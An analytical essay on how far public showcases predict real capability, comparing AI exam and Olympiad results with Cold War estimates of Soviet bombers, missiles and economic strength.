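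Watson's *Jeopardy!* win was a poor guide to its competence in cancer care because the game has little in common with medical work. Each clue has one correct response, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the responses were titles of Wikipedia articles. Cancer specialists work from incomplete records and conflicting studies, and often nobody can say afterwards whether another treatment would have been better. The win was an early sign that computers would answer factual questions in ordinary language, although the chatbots that later did so used different methods.

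### Exam marks in law and medicine

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score of about 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the percentile estimate appeared to rest on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. Martínez also compared GPT-4 with other groups of test-takers.

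| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July test-takers in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. It was about average among candidates who went on to qualify, and weak on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like legal work. OpenAI's figure had made it look exceptional.

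Even the corrected bar exam score only partly predicted how well GPT-4 would do in legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had 60 law students do tasks such as drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and not on every task. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific questions about randomly chosen federal court cases, and GPT-4 made things up in 58% of its answers. People could have predicted from the exam score that GPT-4 would be useful for drafting, but not that it would be an unreliable source on case law, because a human candidate with the same score might not know a case but would seldom invent one.

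Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that GPT-4 also beat the pass mark on US medical licensing questions by more than 20 percentage points. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such knowledge helps patients. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

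When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions directly, the chatbots' answers included a relevant condition in 95% of cases and the right level of care in 56%. For people who used the chatbots, the figures were less than 35% and 44%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

Some of the loss occurred when people left out important symptoms, and the chatbots named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations. The rest occurred because people often failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Licensing exams test neither step, since they supply all the relevant facts and don't require the candidate to explain anything to a worried patient. The exam marks showed that the models could diagnose written cases, but not that the public would get better answers by asking them.

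Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would narrow the gap. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out, because a higher exam mark wouldn't show it.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Working within the students' time limit, each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November 2026.

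People who took the medals as a sign that AI would soon do important research were right, though it was reasonable to doubt it at the time. Olympiad problems have solutions that fit on a few pages, and the people who set them know that a solution exists. Dozens of students win gold every year, and most never solve a famous open problem. In this case, an assessor who expected AI to follow the same pattern would have underestimated it.

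The medals were mainly evidence of where the technology was heading. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from work with newer models at a third company, Anthropic, rather than from the models that won the medals. A buyer who expected a research mathematician in August 2025 would have been disappointed, but a university planning for 2027 would have been right to take the medals seriously.

The medals were a much weaker guide to ability outside mathematics. By late 2026, leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and the newest ones were no better than chance at choosing between safety research proposals.

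Of the five showcases, the Olympiad was the best predictor within its field, and Deep Blue also predicted progress in its own narrow field. The exam marks accurately reflected ability on written questions but were misleading about ability in practice. Watson's win was misleading about how well it would do the work IBM intended it for. None of the five reliably predicted ability in a distant field.

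The Olympiad's success may be due to the companies having general-purpose models and a training method they could keep applying to harder mathematics, whereas IBM had built a machine for each contest. But five cases can't establish such a rule, especially since people remember these five because something dramatic followed. A fair test would start from a list of all the showcases companies announced in a given year, including forgotten ones.

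### Publishing the attempts

Mathematicians have proposed rules that would make showcases easier to interpret. After OpenAI announced a set of results without giving details, an advisory group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked for mathematicians' views and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group recommends that companies publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The group strongly advises against using such releases as marketing.

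OpenAI says it drew on this advice a week later. It published the number of problems tried and the average computing used, which is more than most companies have done. But it summarized the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues note that it provided prompts for only those ten. The average of three hours also doesn't show how much computing the exceptional results used.

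A company could remove most of the remaining doubt by giving an outside body, in advance, a list of problems, the exact version of the model, a budget for each attempt and the rules on human help, and then publishing every outcome. If the model did about as well on problems chosen by outsiders as on the company's own, selection would not explain the company's good results. If the model's success rate collapsed when the budget fell from $100,000 to $100, assessors would know that they could not expect the results a rich organisation had achieved in the showcase.

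The list would have to include work that no program can grade, such as writing a legal memo or planning an experiment, to show whether the success was confined to mathematics. Experts would have to grade the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

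## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Mathematicians can ask an AI company to publish its failed attempts, but nobody could make the Soviet Union disclose its failures in the 1950s. It displayed its newest weapons and kept nearly everything else about them secret. During that decade, American analysts greatly overestimated first its long-range bomber force and then its long-range missile force. Both times the estimates rose after a public display of strength, so the question is how much of the error the display caused.

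### The flypast of July 1955

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted ten of the new Bison bombers flying past, then nine, then another nine. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection for the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's 1983 account of what followed. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they had shown, and so were producing them much faster than anyone had thought. In their joint 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

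Some projections were higher still. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the estimates of 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

According to Kaplan, the projections rested mainly on the Moscow factory that built the Bisons, which the attachés could watch from outside. Analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. They also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The 28 aircraft flown over Moscow could not have produced the projections by themselves, but they seemed to confirm a conclusion the analysts had largely reached already.

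### Did the bombers fly past twice?

Many retellings say that the Soviets tricked the attachés by flying the same aircraft past more than once. In one version, ten Bisons flew past, turned out of sight and came back with eight more, so that 18 aircraft looked like 28. Michael Krepon's *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) describes the same ten bombers, of two types, passing six times while observers counted 60. The two versions can't both be right, and only the first fits the attachés' total. Kaplan says in a footnote that intelligence analysts speculated about such a trick years later, but that nobody has confirmed it.

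Even if the story is true, it explains little of the error. Doubling 18 gives a fleet of 36 and doubling 28 gives 56, a difference of 20 bombers, but the projections were too high by several hundred. The doubling was a guess, and CIA analysts suggested at the time that the Soviets might have flown every Bison they had.

Those analysts were economists who usually studied the Soviet economy, and they knew how Soviet factories numbered their products. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building the bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculations required batches of ten. Air Force analysts replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else they knew, including the flypast.

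A second well-known story about counting bombers is also doubtful in its details. In the story, a U-2 spy plane photographed about 30 Bisons at a single base in July 1956, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realising that they were looking at the entire fleet. The pilot, Martin Knutson, told part of this in an interview published by the National Security Archive. He remembered seeing an airfield full of Bisons and thinking he had found proof of the bomber gap, but they turned out to be all the Bisons there were. However, he couldn't recall how many he saw, and he dated the flight to 1957.

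The CIA's own history of the aircraft, Pedlow and Welzenbach's *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (1998), doesn't fit the part about multiplying. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that the U-2 flights of July 1956 found none at the nine long-range bomber bases they covered. Knutson's full airfield could still be real if it was not one of the nine. But on this account the photographs were evidence against the bomber gap from the start, although the official estimates did not come down until about 1958.

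Knutson's first reaction shows how easy the mistake was. A crowded airfield suggests a huge fleet if other airfields are just as full, but a small one if the rest are empty, and he couldn't tell from the photograph which was true.

### The estimates after Sputnik

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Americans had no ICBM in service, and their tests had failed in public.

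Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the missile estimates as a CIA analyst, reviewed them in November 1968. His summary is in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The table gives the estimates he lists and one from June 1961, taken from an essay by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter in the same collection as Kaplan's chapter. According to a later US estimate published by the State Department, the true number in each case was four, all at one site.

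| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 125 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | 35–50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | 12–25 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time | 2.5–6 |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. In 1957 the agencies estimated what the Soviet Union *could* have if it tried, and from 1960 what it probably *would* have. The first estimate could still be right if the Soviet Union had been able to build 500 missiles but chose to build four. But Stoertz himself calls the 1957 estimate the greatest overestimate of the period, and the agencies meant the figures for 1960 as a forecast.

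### A good rocket and a small force

The agencies mistakenly estimated how many missiles the Soviets would soon have ready from how well the rocket flew. According to Stoertz, the tests and space launches showed that the first missile was powerful and reliable, but gave little sign that the Soviets might have trouble producing and deploying "this cumbersome system in quantity".

American analysts could work out a Soviet missile's size, range and probable warhead by tracking its test flights. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts correctly judged that the Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds. According to Parkinson and Potter, the panel underestimated the rocket's thrust by a quarter, at 750,000 pounds instead of a million. But six months later, US intelligence agencies overestimated the number of launchers at least 35-fold.

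Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, explained the difference in a note of 14 February 1961. He dictated it to help the CIA's director brief Congress, and it was still an unpublished draft when Stoertz found it in 1968. Kent sorted the claims by the evidence behind them:

- There was hard evidence that the Soviet Union had developed an ICBM, from monitoring test flights and photographing the test site.
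- Analysts could determine its range, general design and type of engine with reasonable confidence.
- They could estimate its accuracy, reliability and explosive power within tolerable margins of error.
- On production and deployment the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal", and Kent would have preferred to give no numbers at all.

Kent thought the agencies had to give numbers anyway, because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to. He knew which numbers to distrust, but he didn't know that the numbers were far too high. Seven months later, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25.

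The SS-6 shows why the last item doesn't follow from the others. Its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and couldn't stay in the missile for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. These limitations mattered little for launching a satellite on a chosen day, but a great deal for a weapon that had to stand ready at dozens of sites. The rocket became the mainstay of the Soviet space programme, but US intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a few as weapons and wait for a better design.

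A rough way to put this is

missiles ready to fire = the smaller of (missiles built) and (launchers completed)

If a factory had turned out 200 missiles but the army had finished only four launchers, a surprise attack could have used only four missiles. A test flight is evidence that the factory can make a working missile, but it provides almost none about launchers. American analysts learned this slowly because nobody had deployed an ICBM in 1957, so they had no example to study. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Stoertz said that they came to see how much more was involved than stockpiling missiles. Launchers did not become the main measure until the estimate of February 1960.

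### What it meant to find nothing

By then analysts had been looking for Soviet missile sites for more than two years. In April 1960 a working group from several agencies reported that the test site at Tyuratam was the only operational one, according to an account released by the Department of Defense. Parkinson and Potter say the group had examined about 95 suspected locations. The estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960.

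Stoertz says the estimators had concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. That was true, but a failed search is still worth something, and how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose an analyst thinks a large force and a tiny one equally likely, and that a search would detect a large force 20% of the time and a tiny one never. After one search that finds nothing, the chance of a large force is

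(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

After three independent searches find nothing, the chance that a large force exists is 34%. A single search that would detect a large force 95% of the time lowers the chance to 5% if it finds nothing. These figures are invented, but the real searches before 1961 were more like the less reliable kind. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2, the aircraft made only six more flights deep into the Soviet Union in the 32 months after October 1957. After a Soviet protest, President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months. They ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

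The analysts could have given more weight to the lack of evidence for a large missile program. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated from American experience that building 500 operational missiles on the schedule in the estimates would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. An effort that size should have left traces even where no U-2 had flown. Parkinson and Potter write that the lack of such traces baffled Inlow and his colleagues, but the analysts still did not cut the estimate to anywhere close to the true figure.

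The number of Soviet test flights also suggested that the forecast was wrong. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, heard from the CIA that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. In his firm's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. Lanphier was right that six tests didn't fit a forecast of 100 missiles in 1959 or 1960, but he concluded that there must have been more tests, which someone was hiding from the CIA's director. A committee looked for them and found none. Kaplan reports that over the following months the CIA came to believe that the forecast was wrong instead.

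The search improved suddenly in August 1960, when the first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. By the following summer, satellites had covered most of the suspected areas. That spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that the great missile force was a bluff. His report might not have been enough on its own, but it agreed with the photographs.

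### Why the services disagreed

The armed services had seen the same rocket and satellite and had mostly the same evidence about deployment, but in August 1960 they and the CIA forecast very different forces for mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected 200 ICBMs, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. The actual number of launchers was 91. For mid-1961 the Army and Navy expected about 50, which was still much too high but a quarter of the Air Force's figure. By June 1961 the Army and Navy had lowered their estimate to "a few", which was right, while the Air Force still estimated at least 120.

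The Air Force took the pauses in Soviet missile testing to mean that the missile worked and the Soviets were busy deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the pauses meant that the missile had problems.

The obvious explanation is money. A large Soviet missile force was a good argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. Stoertz, who knew some of the officers, thought most of them were sincere. He thought Air Force officers believed any great power would sensibly want a big missile force, and so expected the Soviets to build one as soon as possible. This resembles human projection, except that the officers projected American military priorities rather than human difficulty. It is also hard to separate from self-interest, because the officers' careers had led them to this belief and given them a reason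 to want it to be true.

Suspicion of motives also did some harm. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low estimates seriously, partly because the Army and Navy clearly stood to gain from them. The Navy also had a record of refusing to believe in Soviet achievements, and its head of intelligence had doubted for years that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The Navy was badly wrong about the bomb, but its low estimates were much closer to the truth.

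### How much of the error was due to Sputnik?

Sputnik shocked the public, but the CIA had been briefing Eisenhower on the Soviet satellite programme since 1955, and in June 1957 its scientists reported that a launch was imminent. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, blame the press for the lasting belief that the launch surprised the government.

Analysts changed their estimates, although an event they already expected shouldn't have changed their minds much. Garthoff notes that from October 1954 to March 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was close to what happened. By December 1957 they had moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. That added an error of about two years to a forecast that had been nearly right, and it is the clearest effect of the displays on the estimates.

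Stoertz explained that the analysts were impressed by the combination of the satellite with a burst of successful missile tests, and by the discovery that one rocket did both jobs. They took this as a sign of a bigger and more vigorous programme than they had expected. But the shared rocket could as easily have made them more cautious, because it meant that the satellite was partly the same evidence again, a little like counting a bomber on its second pass. The missile tests deserved more weight because they actually tested a weapon. They came within weeks of Sputnik, so nobody can now separate the effects of the two.

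The displays explain much less about the size of the forecast. The figure of 500 predated Sputnik. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had arrived at 500 bombers by working out what the Soviets would need to attack the United States, and when the bombers failed to appear, it applied the same number to missiles. He may be overstating this, as Stoertz remembered 100 and 500 as arbitrary round numbers, with analysts estimating when the Soviets would reach each. On either account, nobody derived 500 from anything the Soviets had shown. Sputnik made it easy to go on believing in a huge Soviet striking force just as the evidence for the bombers was collapsing.

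The other causes on Stoertz's list explain different parts of the error. Poor collection explains why it lasted until 1961, but not why the estimates were too high, since poor information could equally have made them too low. Khrushchev's boasts pushed them up. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the largest overestimate had been made more than a year before then.

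Fear for the American bomber bases is probably the most important cause. The analysts worried that a surprise attack in 1961 could destroy most of the force meant to retaliate. Garthoff describes their reasoning that too low an estimate could bring disaster, while too high a one would only mean more insurance than necessary. This makes some sense for planning. If underestimating by one missile does nine times as much harm as overestimating by one, the best figure to plan for is one that the real force has only a 10% chance of exceeding. But that figure misleads people who read it as the most likely one and compare it with the number of missiles their own side expects to have. Politicians and journalists did this with the estimates of the Soviet force, and by 1961 at the latest the real gap was in America's favour.

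The displays probably explain most of the error in timing and a smaller part of the error in numbers. Stoertz gave them a larger role in the public crisis, which he blamed more on the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight than on the estimates. He had helped produce the estimates, so he had some reason to favor that explanation, but the public did have much less other information than he had.

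These two cases are good evidence that a display of performance can be genuine and still reveal very little about quantity. That distinction matters less for an AI model, which is easy to copy. Historians remember both cases because the estimates were so wrong, so they are weak evidence that displays generally make analysts overestimate. Garthoff points out that in the same decade the agencies underestimated the Soviet medium-range bomber force, the number of Soviet soldiers in the early 1950s and the growth of military spending.

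Sputnik did point to where the Soviet Union was heading. Its second generation of missiles was much easier to deploy, and it had 209 launchers by the mid-1960s. In June 1961 the Air Force had forecast 1,450 launchers for 1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971.

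## Judging Soviet science, technology and the economy as a whole

The agencies that got the missile numbers wrong were estimating a single weapon. Other Western analysts had to judge the country as a whole, which could launch the first satellite but couldn't make enough good tyres. Their task was more like judging an AI system's overall capability. If showcase achievements mislead assessors, the rockets should have led these analysts to overrate Soviet industry in general.

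### First claim on the best people

For decades, Soviet planners gave weapons industries first claim on the scarcest people and materials. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, described this priority system in a paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to a congressional committee. Military research had first pick of scientists in fields from applied mathematics to biophysics, and the armed forces got the better materials. In a 1959 estimate, which Smith introduces in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, the US intelligence agencies judged that the missile programme had qualified staff and excellent facilities, and had been a high priority since shortly after the Second World War.

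A success produced this way is ambiguous evidence about the rest of the country. Suppose a rocket programme employs 60 first-rate engineers. The country might have 100 such engineers and assign 60% of them to rockets, or have 300 and assign 20%. The rocket flies equally well in both cases, but the country has 40 first-rate engineers left for everything else in the first case and 240 in the second.

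Secrecy also kept military advances from spreading. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how Anatoly Kitov, a pioneer of Soviet military computing, proposed in 1959 that the armed forces share their computer systems with civilian economic planners. The military rejected the idea and removed him as director of his computing centre, and he lost his party membership. In 1970 the planners ordered a 260% increase in computer production, but the industry was small, copied an IBM design, and could not deliver it. The Soviet Union bought and stole Western machines instead.

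The neglect eventually harmed the favoured sector too. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told a former US official that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two. He said that modern weapons depended on computers, and that even the Defence Ministry did not have one in every office.

### What analysts noticed

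In 1954, CIA economists compared Soviet and American output per worker and found that the Soviet level in 1951 ranged from 15% of the American level in cotton spinning to 73% at blast furnaces, according to the retired CIA economist Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. Other studies from the 1950s described a backward tyre industry and an electrical equipment industry that had higher priority, relatively modern machinery and fast-growing output.

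Analysts found weaknesses even in the showcase achievement. An American assessment of the first three Sputniks, included in Smith's collection, called the third a considerable scientific achievement and noted that the Soviet satellites could carry much larger payloads than American ones, which was evidence of a lead in lifting power. But it described their instruments as generally "heavier and less refined" than similar American equipment, evidence of a lag in electronics, and reported signs that the Soviets had copied some of them.

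In less than two years in the 1950s, a Soviet farming campaign ploughed up an area of new land 25% larger than all the wheat fields in the United States. CIA analysts accepted that this was a striking feat, but they also compared the soil and climate with those of the Canadian wheat belt and looked at 16 years of harvests in similar Soviet regions. They concluded that yields would average little more than half of what official statements implied.

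In *The Technological Level of Soviet Industry* (1977), Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and R. W. Davies compared Soviet and Western technology industry by industry. They found no evidence that the gap had narrowed substantially in 15 to 20 years in most of the technologies they covered. In *The Soviet Union: The Incomplete Superpower* (1986), the Australian defence analyst Paul Dibb argued that the country was a superpower only in military terms. That year the CIA estimated that the Soviets were eight to nine years behind in advanced computer chips, and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western equipment, most of it acquired illegally.

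Some Americans still overrated the Soviet Union in its weakest fields. Leese describes fears in the 1970s that it was closing a "computer gap", despite data to the contrary. He sees these fears as part of a longer American habit of expecting to fall behind, which had earlier led to fears of bomber and missile gaps.

### Adding up an uneven economy

Analysts who knew the strengths and weaknesses still had to combine them into a total. One such total is gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's people and firms produce in a year. The table shows how the CIA compared the two economies for 1955, with Soviet figures as a percentage of American ones.

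| | At ruble prices | At dollar prices | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 21% | 39% | 29% |
| Investment | 49% | 68% | 58% |
| Defence | 75% | 94% | 84% |
| GNP | 27% | 53% | 38% |

The Soviet economy looks twice as large at dollar prices as at ruble prices because the two countries made different mixes of goods. In an invented example, each makes 10 tanks, but the United States makes 100 cars and the Soviet Union only 10. If a tank costs $10 and a car $1, American output is worth $200 and Soviet output $110, or 55% as much. If a tank costs 5 rubles and a car 2, the totals are 250 and 70 rubles, and the Soviet share falls to 28%. Goods that a country specialises in tend to be relatively cheap there, so each economy looks bigger at the other's prices.

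Noren explains that the dollar figure roughly compares the two countries' ability to produce the Soviet mix of goods, while the ruble figure roughly compares their ability to produce the American mix. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, which measures neither ability. A committee of outside economists later called these averages meaningless. An AI model's overall score depends on the choice of weights in the same way.

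The CIA later put Soviet GNP at 60% of the American level in 1976 and, in a new study, at 55% in 1983. It described the 1983 figure as an upper bound because it had not fully allowed for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Charles Wolf, an economist at the research organisation RAND, thought the true figure was no more than 30%. Noren replies that realistic corrections would not bring a 50% ratio below 40%. His defence is more credible because he concedes that the estimates were too high, but he worked on them himself.

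The CIA did better on the trend. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) shows that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan was wrong to claim in 1990 that the agency had kept reporting a soaring economy while the real one was failing. By the mid-1960s, specialists regarded the Soviet slowdown as common knowledge, and newspapers reported it. In the CIA's 1990 figures, annual growth fell from 5.5% in the late 1950s to 1.8% in the early 1980s. Wolf thinks even these growth rates were at least a couple of points too high. Even if he is right, the CIA's estimates fell when actual growth did.

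### The cost of the armed forces

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military burden, the share of GNP spent on defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. Its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 rose from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion, an increase of 62–76%, which is somewhat less than the doubling that people often remember. A later CIA series, in 1982 prices, put the burden at 14–16% from 1960 onwards, about twice the original estimate.

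About 90% of the increase in the agency's estimate came from new information about prices and costs, not from the discovery of more Soviet forces. Analysts could count Soviet ships and tanks fairly well. They estimated what many of them would have cost to build in the United States, then converted the dollars to rubles at a rate that depended on how efficient they thought Soviet arms factories were. They had assumed the factories were very efficient, but when they studied Soviet shipbuilding costs, they found that the basic structure of a large warship cost more than twice as many rubles as they had thought.

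Marshall had argued in September 1975 that the burden was probably 10–20%. He thought the CIA had also left out or undercounted several costs:

- Civilian bodies helped to pay for military training in schools and clubs, which employed an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors.
- Forces in the Soviet Far East cost at least half as much again as similar forces elsewhere, because of the climate and the distance from suppliers.
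- Factories that made both weapons and civilian goods reportedly divided their overheads according to labour costs. If the machines cost 100 rubles to run, and weapons took up 70% of the machine time but only 30% of the labour, the accounts would charge the weapons 30 rubles instead of 70.

The CIA's revised figure fell within Marshall's range, but the range was wide. He also mentioned new intelligence that total Soviet defence spending had been about double the American estimates for several years. The CIA probably used much of the same information for its revision, so his paper wasn't an independent prediction.

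The argument over the Soviet defence burden lasted as long as the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in the spring of 1989 the Soviet defence minister claimed a burden of 3% and Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9%. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated 15–17%, and a private American group, the Committee on the Present Danger, estimated 23–25%. The figures differed partly because people disagreed about what to measure. *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, by the CIA economist Greenslade, begins with a comic poem containing the line "We'd choose a measure if we knew how!"

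Wolf thought the true burden was close to 25%. He may have been making one criticism in two forms, because overstating GNP automatically understates the burden. If Soviet GNP was 30% of the American level instead of 50%, a burden of 15% becomes

15% × (50 ÷ 30) = 25%

This is only a rough check, since the CIA used different prices to calculate the burden and to compare the two economies.

### Did the rockets cause these errors?

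Noren, Marshall and Wolf give mostly economic explanations. Soviet officials set prices without much regard to scarcity. Western analysts struggled to measure quality and overlooked some military costs. Wolf adds that they had too much faith that a planned economy could work. Official statistics could also mislead, but the CIA made its own estimates of industrial growth, which were about two percentage points a year below the official claims in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

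The CIA's method of calculating Soviet GNP also left little room for a showcase effect. The agency added up estimates for industry, farming, transport and other sectors, so a rocket could directly affect only a small part of the total. The division of labour may also have helped, because economists with detailed information on fertiliser plants, for example, had less need than newspaper readers to judge the economy by a satellite. *Watching the Bear* (Haines and Leggett) describes how the armed services and the State Department tried to keep military and political analysis for themselves in the early years, and increasingly left economics to the CIA.

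The belief in efficient arms factories comes closest to a showcase effect. Marshall wrote that many analysts based it partly on the military's privileges, such as its first claim on talent. But a factory with the best engineers and materials can make an excellent missile at enormous expense. The analysts inferred low cost from conditions that mainly favoured high quality. Their mistake was about the arms industry, so it doesn't show that anyone expected Soviet civilian goods, such as tyres, to be good because the rockets were.

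Showcase achievements most plausibly affected judgments of the Soviet economy as a whole in the late 1950s. In April 1958, six months after Sputnik, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, called Soviet economic growth the most serious challenge the United States had ever faced in peacetime. Sputnik may have made the public readier to believe him, but the growth figures were alarming enough without it. The CIA later estimated that the Soviet economy grew by 5.9% a year in the late 1950s and the American economy by 2.3%. At those rates, an economy 38% as large as its rival would catch up in about 28 years. At the 1976–79 rates, 3.0% for the Soviet economy and 4.4% for the American one, it would fall further behind. Dulles's main mistake was to expect the Soviet Union's temporary advantage in growth to last.

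A public display could also correct an exaggerated estimate. In the early 1960s, American analysts disagreed over whether the warhead on a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, weighed about 3,500 or 17,500 pounds. Khrushchev had boasted of a missile that could carry very large bombs, and the SS-8 was the only one that might fit his description. In November 1964 the Soviets drove it through Moscow in a parade. Smith reports that its size and shape showed that the warhead could weigh only 3,000 to 4,000 pounds, and the analysts who had argued that the missile was big gave in.

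### The bomb that came early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September, evidently written without knowledge of the test, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Some Americans had underrated the Soviet Union as a whole. The Soviets tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had thought they might need as long as 20 years, partly because he had a low opinion of their industry and believed they lacked good uranium ore. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, had warned in 1944 that any country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

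Groves's belief in Soviet backwardness was dangerous because it was partly correct. Much of the country was poor and in ruins after the war. But the priority system let the bomb project take what it needed from everyone else, so the average state of Soviet industry was a bad guide to what the project could do. Similarly, the country with only 100 good engineers in the example can still build the rocket.

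The official forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 probably owed more to ignorance than to contempt, and it did allow for one as early as mid-1950. American analysts had few sources inside the country and didn't know how much the Soviets had learned from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the American project. Smith notes that in October 1949 they had so little to work with that they assessed Soviet air-to-air missiles by extrapolating from what the Germans had been developing during the war.

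Better information later revealed other Soviet strengths. Around 1960, American aircraft began to measure Soviet radar signals precisely, and analysts found that the radars covered low altitudes far better than previously estimated, so the US Strategic Air Command changed the routes its bombers would have flown in a war. Smith doesn't explain why the earlier estimate was too low. Still, anyone who assumed that a country with crude electronics must have poor radar would have chosen the wrong routes for the bombers.

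### What net assessment did differently

The Pentagon set up its Office of Net Assessment in 1971, and Marshall became director in October 1973 after leading a similar group in the White House. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, explains that the office studied the United States and its rival together and looked for differences that would matter if they fought. An ordinary threat assessment describes only the rival's forces. The office also followed long-term trends, compared how each side planned to fight, and used war games to test how a conflict might develop.

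In 1966 Marshall pointed to the German attack of 1940, which the Germans won quickly even though the two sides had roughly equal forces and equipment. The radar discovery also shows why it helps to study both sides. Good low-altitude coverage was an important Soviet strength because American bombers planned to fly low, but it would have made little difference against a ballistic missile.

Marshall took the same approach to economics. He distinguished the size of the Soviet military effort, which mattered for comparing forces, from its burden, which affected how long the country could sustain it. He also argued that the burden could feel heavier to Soviet leaders even if its share of GNP stayed the same. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, spends 12 of them on defence and increases that spending by 4.5% a year, or 0.54 units. If the economy grows by 5%, 4.46 extra units are left for everything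 else, but if it grows by 2%, only 1.46 are left. Defence's share of GNP is almost the same in both cases, but with slower growth leaders have about two-thirds less extra output to provide the meat and better flats they promised.

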